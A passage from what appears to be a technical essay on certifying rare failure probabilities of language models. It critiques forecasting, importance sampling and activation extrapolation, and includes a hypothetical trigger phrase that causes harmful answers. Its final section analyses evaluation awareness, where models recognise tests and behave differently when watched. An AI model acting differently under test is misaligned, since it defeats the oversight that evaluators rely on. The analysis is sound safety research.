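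These forecasts are useful, but they were too low 34% of the time, and a 95% confidence upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. Calibrating the method on past forecasts would not make it a distribution-free certificate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to every prompt containing a particular phrase, which appears in one prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores are the same as for a model without the flaw, and so is the forecast, yet the flawed model fails about ten times in a million queries. Any bound that holds for both models has to allow for such a phrase, which brings it back to the 0.3% of the zero-failure rule, even if the tester knows every elicitation probability exactly.

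Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and their deployments are at most a thousand times larger than their tests. They suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or a small trial release. This brings the test distribution closer to the deployment distribution, but users may change their requests as models improve, and attackers adapt. Replaying recorded conversations also tests the new model in situations that the old model created, because the later turns respond to the old model's answers.

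### Searching for prompts and extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a problem small enough to check by brute force. Their models had one, two or four layers. They drew each prompt token independently, and the rare event was the model ranking a target token first as the next token. They ran 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and prompt distribution, and chose target tokens that ranked first with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

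Two of the methods use importance sampling. One makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts towards those with high scores, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. Two other methods need no examples of the rare event. They fit a distribution to the model's activations (its internal numbers) or to its output scores, and extrapolate into the tail. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer of a large model would not have those probabilities.

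The importance-sampling estimates are unbiased in principle, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the weights. If the new distribution makes some tokens half as likely at each of 30 positions, a prompt made entirely of those tokens has a weight of $2^{30}$, about a billion. Unless the tester can show that no such prompt fails, Hoeffding's margin for 65,536 calls is about five million.

A defensive mixture that draws half the prompts from the original distribution keeps the weights to at most 2. But 65,536 calls could then rule out an undiscovered group of failing prompts only if the group's probability were at least 0.009%, which is nine times the largest probability in the study and about 90,000 times the smallest.

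The more elaborate extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same setting, notes that the estimate can be biased unless the activations meet a stronger condition, such as following a joint normal distribution.

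The bias can be large. Suppose both parts have size 1 on most prompts and size 10 on one prompt in 1,000, with independent random signs, so their correlation is zero. The event occurs when both parts equal +10, which happens with probability $0.001/4$, or one in 4,000. Recombining the parts as if they were independent gives $0.0005^2$, or one in four million. This estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 because the two parts are large on the same prompts.

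Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results. Importance sampling requires finding prompts that cause the failure, which may be impossible in a large model, and training against those prompts is close to what developers already do.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that the model responds to a prompt in a test as it would in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can invalidate a certificate if the model behaves differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

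Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the test prompts and never fails on those. If it would fail on a share $f_r$ of them in real use, its failure probability in use is

$$p_{\text{use}} = p_{\text{test}} + r f_r.$$

With $r = 20.6\%$ and a failure probability of 1% in testing, the failure probability in use depends on which prompts the model recognises. If the recognised prompts are no more dangerous than the others, it is $1\%/0.794$, or about 1.3%. If the model would fail on all of them, it is 21.6%. Dangerous requests may well be the easiest to recognise, since testers write so many of them.

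The effect can also be the opposite, because an agent that treats its surroundings as fictional may take actions it would avoid if it recognised them as real. AISI reports mixed findings for its 122 runs and cannot yet say when the agents treated the situation as a test.

Reweighting the prompts cannot correct for a cue that appears in every test prompt but never in use, such as an implausible company name. If the tester counts the cue as part of the state, no tested state can occur in use, so every importance weight is zero and the support condition fails. If the tester leaves the cue out, the states match and every weight can be 1, but any change in behaviour that the cue causes is a conditional shift, which no weighting can correct.

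Discarding the prompts that the model recognised as tests does not solve the problem either. Suppose 206 of 1,000 prompts show signs of recognition and the other 794 produce no failures. The exact upper bound from the 794 is about 0.4% at 95% confidence, but it covers only the kind of prompt that the model does not recognise, which may exclude the dangerous ones. Counting all 206 as failures gives a valid bound of about 23%, provided that the tester has identified every case of recognition and the prompts otherwise come from the target distribution. If the model recognises some tests without any visible sign, even this bound can be too low.
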